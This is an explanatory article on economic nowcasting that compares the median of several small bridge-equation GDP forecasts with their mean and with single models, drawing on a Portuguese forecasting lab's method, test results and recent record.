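# The Median of Several Simple Forecasts as a Nowcasting Rule, Compared with the Mean and with Single Models

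## What is a nowcast, and what does it mean to combine several?

A nowcast is an estimate of an official economic figure, made before the statistical office publishes it, for a period that is still running or has just ended. The figure is most often the quarterly growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Economists borrowed the word, which joins "now" and "forecasting", from meteorology. *Nowcasting with daily data* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2011) defines nowcasting as predicting the present, the very near future and the very recent past. The definition includes the past because official figures are published late. Unlike a meteorologist, who knows today's weather, an economist in May doesn't know how fast the economy is growing and won't see an official figure until about the end of July.

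Central banks are the main users of nowcasts, and they usually have more than one to look at. On 28 October 2026, the day before the first official figure for US growth in the third quarter, the economics blog Econbrowser charted nowcasts from the Atlanta Fed, the New York Fed and EconVitals alongside the average answer from a Wall Street Journal survey (*On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release*, 2026). A user can choose one nowcast or combine several. The mean nowcast is their equal-weight average. The median nowcast is the middle value when they are sorted by size, or the midpoint of the two middle values if there is an even number of them. One system for Portuguese GDP publishes the median of the nowcasts from several small regressions.

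### Why GDP figures come late

Tax records and other comprehensive sources can take months or years to reach statisticians, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026). If statistical offices waited for the full economic census, they could publish GDP only once every five years. They instead publish an early estimate from partial data and then revise it. BEA publishes its "advance" estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second estimate at 60 days and a third at 90. It publishes larger updates every autumn and roughly every five years.

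The euro area has a similar calendar. Eurostat publishes flash estimates about 30 and 45 days after the quarter ends and fuller ones after about 65 and 110 days (*GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area*, 2026). Portugal's statistical institute, INE, also publishes a 30-day flash estimate, followed by detailed accounts about 60 days after the quarter (ECO News, *GDP grew 1.9% year-on-year in the second quarter*, 2025). The first official figure for a quarter therefore comes about four months after the quarter begins. The wait was longer after the US government shutdown of 2025, when BEA (2025) cancelled its advance estimate for the third quarter and scheduled the first figure for 23 December, 84 days after the quarter had ended.

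American and European growth rates are not directly comparable because BEA's headline figure is how much GDP would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, while Eurostat and INE report growth over the quarter. The 3.4% in BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) is 0.8% as a quarterly rate.

### From a monthly indicator to a GDP figure

While GDP is missing, monthly series such as business surveys and industrial production keep coming out. A bridge equation turns them into a GDP nowcast. It is a small regression of quarterly GDP growth on quarterly averages of monthly indicators, and central banks use it widely because it is easy to estimate and easy to explain. Schumacher (2014), in *MIDAS and bridge equations*, sets out a version with one indicator and several of its past values. Without those past values it is

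y(t) = a + b · y(t−1) + c · x(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is GDP growth in quarter t, x(t) is the indicator's value for the same quarter, and e(t) is the part of growth that the other terms don't explain. The forecaster estimates a, b and c by ordinary least squares, which picks the values that minimize the sum of squared errors over past quarters.

During the quarter, x(t) is incomplete because it covers three months, some of which have not happened yet. Even for the months that have, survey results may be out weeks before industrial production figures. Forecasters call this uneven end of a dataset the ragged edge. They usually fill in the missing values with a second small regression, which predicts the monthly indicator from its own past values (an autoregression, or AR model).

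Take an invented case. It is early May, the task is to nowcast the second quarter, and the indicator is a business survey that stood at 10 in April. Suppose that in past data the best prediction of next month's survey is 2 plus 0.7 times this month's. May is then 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9, and June is 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.3. The average of 10, 9 and 8.3 is 9.1, and this goes into the bridge equation as x(t). If GDP grew by 0.5% in the first quarter and the estimates are a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and c = 0.04, the nowcast is

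0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 9.1 = 0.56%

At the end of May, the survey comes out at 6 instead of the projected 9. This lowers the June projection to 6.2, the quarter's average to 7.4 and the nowcast to 0.50%. The coefficients of the bridge equation don't change, because the forecaster can re-estimate them only when a full quarter of data is available.

In mid-April, first-quarter GDP would have been missing too. The forecaster would then run the equation twice, first to estimate the first quarter and then to estimate the second, using the first estimate as y(t−1). Schumacher describes this as the normal situation in the euro area in 2014, when a quarter's GDP came out in the middle of the second month of the next quarter. The 30-day flash estimate has since shortened that delay.

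A plain average suits a survey. An indicator that comes as month-on-month growth rates needs different weights, and Schumacher gives them as 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, running from the last month of the current quarter back to the middle month of the previous one. The reason is arithmetic. Growth in April raises the level of production in April, May and June, while growth in June raises June alone. Growth in March also lifts all three months of the new quarter, but it lifts one month of the old quarter as well, which leaves a net weight of two. (Dividing the weighted sum by three gives the quarter's growth in percent. Without the division, the coefficient c absorbs the difference.)

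The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow applies bridge equations to the separate components of GDP and adds up the results, as *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes.

One of the two main alternatives is a MIDAS (mixed-data sampling) regression, which relates quarterly GDP growth directly to monthly or daily data and estimates the weights on the lags instead of fixing them in advance. A formula with two or so parameters usually generates all the weights, so a year of monthly values requires few coefficients. The forecaster estimates a separate equation for each horizon and does not need to fill in May and June first.

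Many economic series rise and fall together, so a factor model summarizes hundreds of them in a few common movements, called factors, and relates GDP growth to those factors. Many central banks use a factor model as their baseline, and the New York Fed's nowcast comes from one.

Schumacher compared MIDAS and bridge equations on euro-area data and found that which did better depended on the indicator and the years tested. This is a fair part of the case for running several models at once.

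### How forecasters score a nowcast

The error of a nowcast is the gap between it and the official figure. Over a test of T quarters with errors e₁ to e_T, three summaries are common:

MAE = (|e₁| + … + |e_T|) / T

MSE = (e₁² + … + e_T²) / T

RMSE = √MSE

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a miss, ignoring its sign, in percentage points of growth. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared misses, so large ones count more, and its square root, the RMSE, is in percentage points again. The MAE and RMSE can rank two models differently. Suppose one model misses by 0.2 points in each of four quarters, and another is exactly right in three quarters and misses by 0.6 in the fourth. The first model has the higher MAE, 0.20 against 0.15, but the lower RMSE, 0.20 against 0.30.

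Squaring the errors also means that a crisis can dominate a test's results. For nowcasts from the last month of the quarter, Schumacher's benchmark, an AR model that predicts GDP growth from its own past, had an MSE of 2.26 in 2008–2009 and 0.10 in 2010–2013, or RMSEs of about 1.5 and 0.3 points. The eight quarters of 2008–2009 are a third of the combined sample but account for about 92% of its total squared error.

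A regression tends to fit the quarters used to estimate it better than other quarters, so a serious test is out-of-sample, which means scoring the model on quarters left out of the estimation. Schumacher estimated each model on a moving window of 96 months of data, used it to nowcast a quarter the window had not reached, and then moved the window forward, repeating this from the start of 2008 to the end of 2013. Each quarter was nowcast three times, once at the end of each month.

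Ideally, such a test would also use the data as they stood on each date. That requires an archive of past data, and Schumacher did not have a long enough one for monthly euro-area series. He instead ran the test in pseudo real time, as many studies do, by taking the latest revised data and removing whatever statistical offices would not yet have published at each date. This reproduces the ragged edge, but the models get cleaner data than any forecaster had at the time. Schumacher doubted that real-time data would change the results much.

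Revisions to the target also change a nowcast's measured error. The day before the October release, the Atlanta Fed's nowcast for US final sales to private domestic purchasers (consumer spending plus private fixed investment) was 4.7% at an annual rate. BEA reported 4.9%, so the nowcast was 0.2 points too low. Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 5.8%, which made the nowcast 1.1 points too low. The same release raised GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, a larger revision than usual. BEA (2023) put the average revision to GDP growth, regardless of sign, at 0.5 points between the advance and second estimates and 1.2 points between the advance and latest estimates, all at annual rates.

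Portuguese revisions look smaller, but so are the growth rates. Machado (2026), in *Economia portuguesa trava no terceiro trimestre para 0,2% em cadeia*, reported INE's first figure for the third quarter of 2026 as 0.2%. A month later, with new source data and revised projections, INE raised the figure to 0.3%, according to RTP's *Crescimento da economia revisto em alta para 0,3% no 3.º trimestre* (2026). A nowcast of 0.3% would therefore have been 0.1 points too high against the October figure but would have matched the one from the end of November. The first-quarter figure changed more, from 0.0% in Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.1% in both the euro area and the EU* (2026), published in April, to 0.2% in the October tables. When the MAEs of two nowcasting methods differ by a few hundredths of a point, it is worth checking which release the test used as the actual value.

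The best model in hindsight is the one with the lowest error once a test is over. It is a hard standard to meet, because nobody could have picked that model at the start. In Schumacher's results for 2008–2009, again for the last month of the quarter, the best tenth of the bridge equations had an MSE no higher than 0.28 times the benchmark's, while the middle equation's was 0.68 times the benchmark's.

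### Five nowcasts, two outcomes

Suppose five models produce nowcasts for the same quarter, and one nowcast is far from the rest. The numbers are invented and in percent.

| | Nowcast | Absolute error if growth is 0.3 | Absolute error if growth is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Model D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model E | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
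| Median | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The median is model C's 0.4. The mean is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 1.6) / 5 = 0.6, which is higher than four of the five nowcasts because model E's nowcast, 1.6, is so much larger than the others.

If the official figure turns out to be 0.3, model E was wrong. The median misses by 0.1 and the mean by 0.3. Model B was exactly right, but no one could know that before the official figure came out.

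If the official figure were 0.7 with the same nowcasts, models A to D would all be too low and model E much too high. These errors partly offset each other in the mean, which would miss by 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the median. The mean would also be closer than any of the five models.

With these nowcasts, the median of 0.4 and the mean of 0.6 are equally accurate if growth turns out to be 0.5. The median is closer if growth is lower than that, and the mean is closer if it is higher. Raising model E's nowcast doesn't change the median as long as it stays above 0.4, but each extra point raises the mean by 0.2. If model E had produced 3.6, the mean would have been 1.0, and growth would have had to exceed 0.7 for the mean to be closer.

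## How does a nowcast built from the median of small regressions work?

The Portuguese system belongs to the Católica Lisbon Forecasting Lab (NECEP), a research group at a Lisbon business school. NECEP started in 2005, subscribers pay for its work, and it publishes a newsletter with a GDP nowcast every quarter. Assunção and Fernandes (2022), in *Nowcasting GDP*, describe the method and test it on past data. They also run the system, Assunção as the lab's coordinator and Fernandes as its senior economist. *Nowcasting the Portuguese GDP with Monthly Data* (Assunção and Fernandes, 2022), a preprint released two months earlier, reports the same results with more detail on the individual models.

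The lab fills in the missing months of each indicator, averages the months into quarters and runs several bridge equations (six in the test). It then makes a second version of each model's nowcast by adding that model's most recent error. The final nowcast is the median of these twelve numbers.

### Filling in the missing months

The lab usually publishes about ten days after the quarter ends, a point Assunção and Fernandes call day 100. By then it has all three months of the business and consumer surveys, cement sales and car sales. It has two months of industrial production and card transactions, and one month of exports and imports of goods and services. At day 60 it has two months of the surveys, one month of most other series, and no trade data for the quarter.

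Where Schumacher's bridge equations fill the gaps with an autoregression, the lab uses a trend. It fits a smooth line T through each monthly series Z with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which picks the line that minimizes

Σ (Z(s) − T(s))² + λ · Σ [(T(s) − T(s−1)) − (T(s−1) − T(s−2))]²

The first sum is small when the line stays close to the data, and the second is small when the line's slope changes little from month to month. λ sets the balance between the two sums, and in the preprint it is 14,400, a common choice for monthly data. To project the next month, the lab adds the latest monthly change in the trend to the latest value.

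Suppose a survey stood at 98 in April and 100 in May, and its trend rose by 0.5 in May. The trend rule adds that 0.5 to the May reading, which gives a projection of 100.5 for June and a quarterly average of (98 + 100 + 100.5) / 3 = 99.5. Because the rule starts from the latest reading, an odd figure for May carries directly into the June projection, whereas an autoregression would usually pull the projection back towards the survey's long-run average.

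For noisy series such as industrial production, cement sales and card transactions, the lab therefore starts from the average of the last three months. If an index was 104 in March, 96 in April and 103 in May, that average is 101. The average is centred on April, two months before June, so the lab adds two months of trend growth. If the trend rises by 0.2 a month, the June projection is 101.4. The simpler rule would have given 103.2.

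Exports and imports need extra steps. At day 100 the lab has second-month data for trade in goods but not in services, so it uses a small regression to estimate that month's total from goods alone. The monthly figures are also in current prices, while GDP growth is in volumes, so the lab converts them with another regression that uses the previous quarter's trade prices and the price of Brent oil.

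### Six equations with much in common

Each bridge equation predicts year-on-year growth, meaning growth relative to the same quarter of the previous year. All six equations include GDP growth accumulated over the previous three quarters, the European Commission's Economic Sentiment Indicator, industrial production and cement sales. Their other explanatory variables differ. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in year-on-year growth between 1996 and 2019 that the equation accounts for.

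| Model | Variables besides the four common ones | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economic Climate Indicator | 0.948 |
| 2 | Economic Climate Indicator, exports, imports | 0.968 |
| 3 | Car sales | 0.938 |
| 4 | Card transactions | 0.950 |
| 5 | Card transactions, exports, imports | 0.964 |
| 6 | Economic Climate Indicator, Euro-coin | 0.951 |

The Economic Climate Indicator is a survey-based index from INE. Euro-coin is a monthly indicator of euro-area activity from the Bank of Italy and the research network CEPR. Assunção and Fernandes deflate card transactions by consumer prices.

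Model 1, with its coefficients estimated on all 96 quarters, is

y(t) = 0.736 + 0.497 · past growth + 0.055 · (sentiment − 100) + 0.310 · climate + 0.068 · production + 0.018 · cement

Say growth over the previous three quarters added up to 1.5%, sentiment stands at 102, the climate indicator at 1, industrial production is flat on the year and cement sales are up 2%. The equation gives 1.94% for year-on-year growth. Taking away the 1.5% leaves about 0.44% for the current quarter. (The journal article writes the equations in changes in the level of GDP, and the preprint in percentage growth rates. The coefficients are identical in both, and they make sense only as growth rates.)

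Assunção and Fernandes also estimated the equations on 1996–2005 alone and found broadly similar coefficients, though this is truer of past growth and cement sales than of some other variables. The coefficient on Euro-coin was 0.200 in the short sample, with a standard error of 0.463, and 0.662 in the full sample. Industrial production was not statistically significant in any of the six equations before 2006. A forecaster in the early years of the test would therefore have used rather different models from those in the final table.

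### Why R² is so high

An R² above 0.9 would be remarkable for quarterly growth. For year-on-year growth it is much less so, because most of the target is already history. Growth over a year is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates:

y(t) ≈ g(t) + g(t−1) + g(t−2) + g(t−3)

The last three terms are the "past growth" that appears in every equation. Once the previous quarter's GDP is published, the forecaster knows three of the four terms. If quarterly growth rates were unrelated to each other and equally variable, a forecaster with no information about the current quarter could add the average quarterly rate to the three known rates and reach an R² of 0.75.

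Subtracting past growth from both sides of a bridge equation turns it into an equation for the current quarter's growth, with the same errors. The R² changes because it now measures those errors against the variation in quarterly growth rather than year-on-year growth. Model 1's typical residual is 0.556 points and its R² is 0.948, which implies that year-on-year growth had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a plausible figure used here for illustration, the same residuals would give an R² of only about 0.5.

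For the same reason, the errors in percentage points are easier to interpret than R². An error of 0.4 points in year-on-year growth is also an error of about 0.4 points in quarterly growth, if INE has already published the earlier quarters and does not revise them.

### From six nowcasts to twelve

If a model's nowcast was too low last quarter, something it leaves out may still be pushing growth up. The lab therefore computes a corrected nowcast for each model:

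corrected nowcast = simple nowcast + (last quarter's actual growth − the model's nowcast for last quarter)

Here is an invented quarter, in percent, year on year.

| Model | Simple nowcast | Last error | Corrected nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | +0.4 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | +0.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | +0.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | +0.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.7 | +0.5 | 2.2 |

When the twelve nowcasts are sorted by size, the sixth and seventh are both 2.0, so the median is 2.0. If past growth was 1.5%, this means growth of 0.5% in the current quarter. The median of the six simple nowcasts alone would be 1.85, and the median of the six corrected ones would be 2.2.

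Assunção and Fernandes scored both the median of the six simple nowcasts (the "uncorrected median" below) and the median of all twelve (the "corrected median").

### The test on 72 quarters

The test covers the first quarter of 2002 to the last quarter of 2019. For each quarter, Assunção and Fernandes made nowcasts with the data that would have been available at days 0, 30, 60, 90 and 100. The sample includes the global recession of 2008–2009 and the euro-area debt crisis. They stopped before the pandemic, which in their view caused a break in the GDP series and called for a different method.

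| Data available at | MAE, uncorrected median | MAE, corrected median | RMSE, uncorrected median | RMSE, corrected median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Day 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Day 60 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Day 90 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Day 100 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The corrected median's error falls by 0.15 points between the start of the quarter and the usual publication date. More than half of that drop occurs between days 30 and 60. Until 2020, INE published GDP 45 days after the end of the quarter, so at days 0 and 30 the previous quarter's GDP was also missing, and the equations used two quarters of past growth instead of three.

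Portuguese GDP grew by about 0.5% in an average quarter. Assunção and Fernandes conclude that an MAE of 0.51 at day 0 is too large to tell whether the economy is growing, and that 0.36 at day 100 allows a good deal of confidence. The second conclusion seems a little generous. If errors at day 100 are normally distributed around zero with an RMSE of 0.48, a nowcast of 0.5% leaves roughly a 15% chance that GDP fell, compared with about 22% at day 0.

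The correction helps less than its authors suggest. They describe the gain as evident from day 60 onwards, but the correction lowers the MAE by 0.03 at days 60 and 100 and doesn't change it at day 90. The RMSE improves at day 60, gets slightly worse at day 90 and doesn't change at day 100. It is also unclear which error they added at days 0 and 30, when the previous quarter's GDP was not yet out.

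The results also average over very different periods. The corrected median's MAE at day 100 was 0.36 over all 72 quarters but 0.42 for 2002–2015, so it must have been about 0.15 over the last 16 quarters. The lab's method was therefore far more accurate during the steady growth of 2016–2019 than in the years before.

#### Against the Theta method

As a benchmark, Assunção and Fernandes used the Theta method, which forecasts GDP from its own past without monthly data. It fits a straight line to the level of GDP, then creates a second series by doubling GDP's distance from that line. It extends the line, forecasts the second series by exponential smoothing (a weighted average in which older values count for less), and takes the mean of the two forecasts.

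Theta's MAE was 0.59 for forecasts two quarters ahead, the right comparison for days 0 and 30, and 0.54 for forecasts one quarter ahead. The corrected median at day 100 is therefore a third better than Theta. Adding the last error to the Theta forecasts raised their MAE to 0.61 and 0.56.

This Theta forecast may be a weak opponent, however. Assunção and Fernandes gave the latest figure a weight of 0.3 in the smoothing, because they had estimated a moving-average coefficient of 0.28 for changes in Portuguese GDP. But smoothing with a weight γ is the best forecast when changes in the series follow

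e(t) − (1 − γ) · e(t−1)

where e(t) is a random shock. A weight of 0.3 goes with a coefficient of −0.7. A coefficient of +0.28 would call for as much weight on the latest figure as the method allows. With only 0.3, the smoothed series trails behind GDP whenever growth changes, so a better-tuned Theta forecast would probably have narrowed the gap.

The gap was already narrower in calm years. For 2016–2019, the same subtraction as before gives an MAE of 0.21 for the corrected Theta forecast and 0.15 for the corrected median at day 100. Both numbers are approximate because they come from rounded averages.

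#### Against the central bank's factor model

The more demanding comparison is with the targeted diffusion index, a factor model from the Portuguese central bank. It uses all the factors, rather than only a few as an ordinary factor model does, and gives more weight to those that correlate with GDP growth. According to Assunção and Fernandes, central bank researchers found that it cut the mean squared error by 63% relative to a simple autoregression, compared with about 50% for an ordinary factor model.

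The factor model's published results cover the 56 quarters from 2002 to 2015. Its MAE was 0.41, against 0.42 for the corrected median at day 100, but its RMSE was higher, at 0.55 against 0.53. The median did somewhat worse earlier in the quarter, with an MAE of 0.46 at day 60 and 0.47 at day 90. These differences were not tested statistically, and with 56 quarters a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is too small to rank one method above the other.

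A tie is still a good result for the lab because it used only about ten public series and ordinary least squares to match a method that can involve hundreds of series. An outsider can also see which indicator moved the nowcast. However, the lab's equations predict only total GDP, not consumption or investment.

#### How far to trust the test

Assunção and Fernandes re-estimated the coefficients as the test went along, starting from at most 24 quarters of data. That is very little for model 2, which has eight coefficients including the constant. They don't mention an archive of old figures, so the test seems to be pseudo-real-time.

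The choice of models is a bigger worry. The six equations come from the collection the lab was using at the end of 2019, and the lab adds equations after large misses. Some of the variables may have been included because of what the lab learned from quarters that are in the test, and a forecaster in 2002 would not have known to pick them. Re-estimating the coefficients does not correct this, and the out-of-sample errors of the system as it stood at each date could well have been higher.

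The live system also uses more equations than the six in the test, which Assunção and Fernandes describe in the preprint as part of a pool of more than thirty then in use. During the pandemic, the lab added models with retail trade and fuel sales. Assunção and Fernandes consider this flexibility a main advantage of the median, because the lab can add a model without changing anything else.

### The "median" of two nowcasts

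For each model, Assunção and Fernandes plotted the MAE of the simple nowcast, the corrected nowcast and "the median of these two estimates". The corrected nowcast was generally no better than the simple one, except in some cases for model 3. The median always had a lower MAE than either, which they found unsurprising because medians remove noise well.

The median of two numbers is their mean, which here is the simple nowcast plus half of the last error. The result is therefore evidence about how much of the error to add and has no bearing on medians.

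The case for adding half is easy to work out. Let e(t) be the error of the simple nowcast, with mean zero and variance σ², and let φ be the correlation between one quarter's error and the next (the autocorrelation). If the forecaster adds a share k of the last error, the new error is e(t) − k · e(t−1), and its expected square is

σ² · (1 + k² − 2kφ)

The mean squared error is σ² with no correction (k = 0), σ² · (1.25 − φ) with half a correction (k = ½), and σ² · (2 − 2φ) with a full correction (k = 1). Half a correction therefore beats none when φ is above 0.25. A full correction beats none only when φ is above 0.5, and it beats half only when φ is above 0.75. The table gives the mean squared error relative to no correction.

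| Autocorrelation φ | No correction | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The best share to add is φ. If the errors are normally distributed, the same thresholds hold for the MAE, because the MAE is then a fixed fraction of the RMSE.

The charts look as they would if φ were between 0.25 and 0.5 for most of the models, and perhaps a little higher for model 3. That range is plausible because consecutive year-on-year figures have three of their four quarters of growth in common, while the equations pass on only about half of past growth, with coefficients between 0.45 and 0.55. If GDP unexpectedly drops by one point, the indicators don't pick up the drop, and the loss is permanent, then next quarter's year-on-year figure is also a full point lower. The model's nowcast falls by only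 half a point, so half of the first error remains.

The median of all twelve nowcasts similarly applies only part of the correction. If every model missed by about the same amount last quarter, the corrected nowcasts are the simple ones shifted up or down by that amount, and the median falls near the middle of the two sets. The fall in MAE from 0.39 to 0.36 at day 100 is therefore best read as the effect of a partial correction.

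Pooling the two sets can even remove the median's protection against outliers when all the models missed by a large amount in the same direction last quarter. If the six models from before, with simple nowcasts from 1.6 to 2.1, were all 1.0 too low last quarter, their corrected nowcasts run from 2.6 to 3.1. The median of the twelve is then 2.35, halfway between the highest simple nowcast, 2.1, and the lowest corrected one, 2.6. If the model at 2.1 had produced 2.5 instead, the median would have risen to 2.55, while the mean of the twelve would have risen only a third as much, from 2.35 to 2.42.

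A simple way to avoid this is to take the median of the six simple nowcasts and then add a share of that median's own last error, though Assunção and Fernandes did not try it. The median is 1.85 with the original numbers, and it stays at 1.85 when the 2.1 becomes 2.5.

### What they did not compare

Assunção and Fernandes call the median robust and credit it with much of the system's success, but they never computed the mean of the same nowcasts, so we can't tell from their results which works better. They also used six models throughout, so they didn't test whether three would have been enough or thirty would be better.

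Single-model errors appear only in charts, for model 1 in the journal article and for all six models in the preprint, so there is no tabulated single-model MAE to compare with the median's 0.39. The closest substitute is the typical residual of each equation over 1996–2019, which ranges from 0.44 points for model 2 to 0.61 for model 3. The uncorrected median's RMSE at day 100 is 0.48, near the low end of that range, even though the residuals come from equations fitted to those same quarters with complete data. This hints that combining the models helped, but the RMSE and the residuals cover different periods.

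Assunção and Fernandes support their claim that the median removes noise by citing a 1999 article by Wen and Zeng on a nonlinear filter for economic time series. A median filter of that kind replaces each month's value in a single series with the median of the values around it, which removes a spike that lasts only a month. This works because the neighbouring months are a guide to what the spiky month's value should have been. The lab instead takes the median across models in a single quarter, which works only if most of the models are close to the truth. How often that happens depends on how the models' errors are related, which an article about filtering one series can't establish.

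### The lab's nowcasts for 2025 and 2026

The lab's newsletters contain more recent nowcasts, made before anyone knew the outcome. The table compares them with the official quarterly growth rates that the lab printed in its next newsletter. For the second quarter of 2026, the outcome comes from Machado (2026), *Crescimento da economia no terceiro trimestre foi de 0,3% em cadeia*, which reports 0.9%.

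| Quarter | Nowcast (%) | Official figure (%) | Nowcast minus official (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| 2025 Q2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 2026 Q1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| 2026 Q2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The MAE over these six quarters is 0.28, or 0.20 without the first of them. Forecasting the long-run average of 0.5% every time would have given an MAE of 0.47. The MAE of 0.28 is better than the 0.36 in the test and worse than the roughly 0.15 for 2016–2019, but six quarters are too few to conclude much from either comparison. INE later revised its figure for the first quarter of 2026 to 0.2%, which matches the nowcast exactly and would lower the MAE to 0.25.

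This record covers the lab's final numbers, which may not be strictly the median. The public summaries leave open whether the lab adjusted those numbers by judgement, and they contain no results for individual models. NECEP's *Quarterly Newsletter 84* (2026) gives some idea of what the lab was weighing. Cement sales and exports pointed to stagnation or even a contraction in early 2026, while retail sales and the sentiment indicator looked normal, and the lab settled on 0.2%.

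The one large miss was in the first quarter of 2025. NECEP's *Quarterly Newsletter 80* (2025) forecast that growth would slow to 0.2% after a very strong 1.5% at the end of 2024, but GDP fell by 0.5%. Banco BPI's *Flash Notes* (2025) also called the fall unexpected and attributed it to probable one-off factors, such as consumers pulling back after a spending surge and a rebound in imports. NECEP's *Quarterly Newsletter 81* (2025) attributed the surprise to the price index that statisticians use to deflate private consumption, which had risen much faster than consumer prices. None of the six equations in the published test includes that index.

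The nowcast for the following quarter, 0.7%, was exactly right. If the lab had subtracted 0.7 points to correct for the previous miss, it would have announced zero growth. Such a correction helps when the cause of an error persists, but here growth rebounded.

In NECEP's *Quarterly Newsletter 82* (2025) and *Quarterly Newsletter 83* (2026), the lab nowcast growth of 0.6% for both the third and the fourth quarter of 2025, and both figures were too low. Its nowcast for the second quarter of 2026 was also too low. The lab had warned in NECEP's *Quarterly Newsletter 85* (2026) that this estimate had difficulty capturing the growth of the active population, which had risen by 0.8% in a single quarter. When the first official figure came out three weeks later, the lab named the active population as the main driver of growth, according to Executive Digest's *Católica aponta crescimento elevado do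 PIB no 2.º trimestre* (2026). The six published equations have no population or employment variable. If the models in the live pool also lack these variables, they will all tend to be too low in such a quarter, and so will their median.

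## Why does combining models reduce absolute error?

An error that all the models share, such as one from leaving out population growth, goes straight into their mean and their median. Combining can only reduce the part of the error on which the models differ. Model i's error in a given quarter, its nowcast minus the official figure, therefore splits into two parts:

eᵢ = c + uᵢ

Here c is the common error, which all the models share in that quarter, and uᵢ is the model-specific error. The error of the mean nowcast is c plus the mean of the uᵢ. The error of the median nowcast is c plus the median of the uᵢ, because adding the same number to every value in a list raises its median by that number. Neither method reduces c, but positive and negative values of uᵢ can offset each other.

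### Where the two parts come from

A revision to GDP changes every model's error by the same amount. When Portugal's statistical institute raised one quarter's growth from 0.2% to 0.3%, the error of every nowcast for that quarter changed by 0.1 percentage points.

Models that share an indicator also share most of the error it causes. Industrial production is in all six equations of the Portuguese lab's published test, with a coefficient of 0.068 in model 1. If an early release overstates production growth by 2 points, model 1's nowcast is 0.14 points too high, and the other five are off by amounts that depend on their own coefficients. A wrong projection for a missing month also affects every equation that includes the indicator, because they all use the same projection.

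Model-specific error comes from differences between the equations. Only model 3 includes car sales, so an unusual month for car sales affects only that model's nowcast. Estimation also adds some noise, because the coefficients partly reflect chance events in the quarters used to fit them. However, equations fitted to the same quarters will share some of this noise.

Some errors are shared by several models but not all. Models 1, 2 and 6 all use the Economic Climate Indicator, so a misleading survey pushes half of the pool's forecasts in the same direction. This error counts as model-specific in the split because it does not affect the other three models, but it will not cancel as easily as six unrelated errors would.

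Diron (2006), in *Short-term forecasts of euro area real GDP growth*, used four years of archived data to divide forecast errors by source: the specification of the model, wrong projections of the monthly indicators, revisions to those indicators, and revisions to GDP. Data on actual activity, such as industrial production, gave more accurate forecasts than surveys or financial indicators, but this advantage was offset because activity data are published late and are hard to project. Equations using the two kinds of data therefore have errors from partly different sources, which is a reason to include both in a pool.

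A pool can still have a large error that its models share. In *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*, Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz (2025) report that the European Central Bank's earlier system, which took the mean of forecasts from six bridge equations, tended to underpredict euro-area growth from 2022 to mid-2025. They point to a weaker relation between surveys and activity and to a lack of hard data on services, neither of which averaging could fix.

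The best measurements of how much error forecasters share come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists now run by the Philadelphia Fed. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) compared 1,229 pairs of forecasters of US GDP. Errors were negatively correlated in only one pair, and few correlations were below 0.4. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) estimated an average correlation of 0.80 for growth and 0.58 for inflation at the shortest horizon it studied.

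If all forecasters are equally accurate and their specific errors are unrelated, this correlation equals the common error's share of the mean squared error. Under these assumptions, about four fifths of the squared error in the growth forecasts was common error, which averaging cannot remove. Bridge equations that share four variables could easily have more similar errors than economists at different firms.

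### The mean is never worse than the average model

Let P be the sum of the errors of the models that are too high in a quarter, and N the sum of the errors, ignoring sign, of those that are too low. With n models:

average absolute error of the models = (P + N) / n

absolute error of the mean nowcast = |P − N| / n

The second can't exceed the first, because P and N are both zero or positive. The difference between them is

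gain = 2 × (the smaller of P and N) / n

The gain is zero if all the models are too high or all are too low. The five nowcasts from the earlier example (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.6) show how much the gain depends on where the official figure falls.

| Official growth (%) | P | N | Average model's absolute error | Mean nowcast's absolute error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
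| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, say that two estimates bracket the truth when they fall on different sides of it. In their experiments, people often wrongly expected the average of two estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge.

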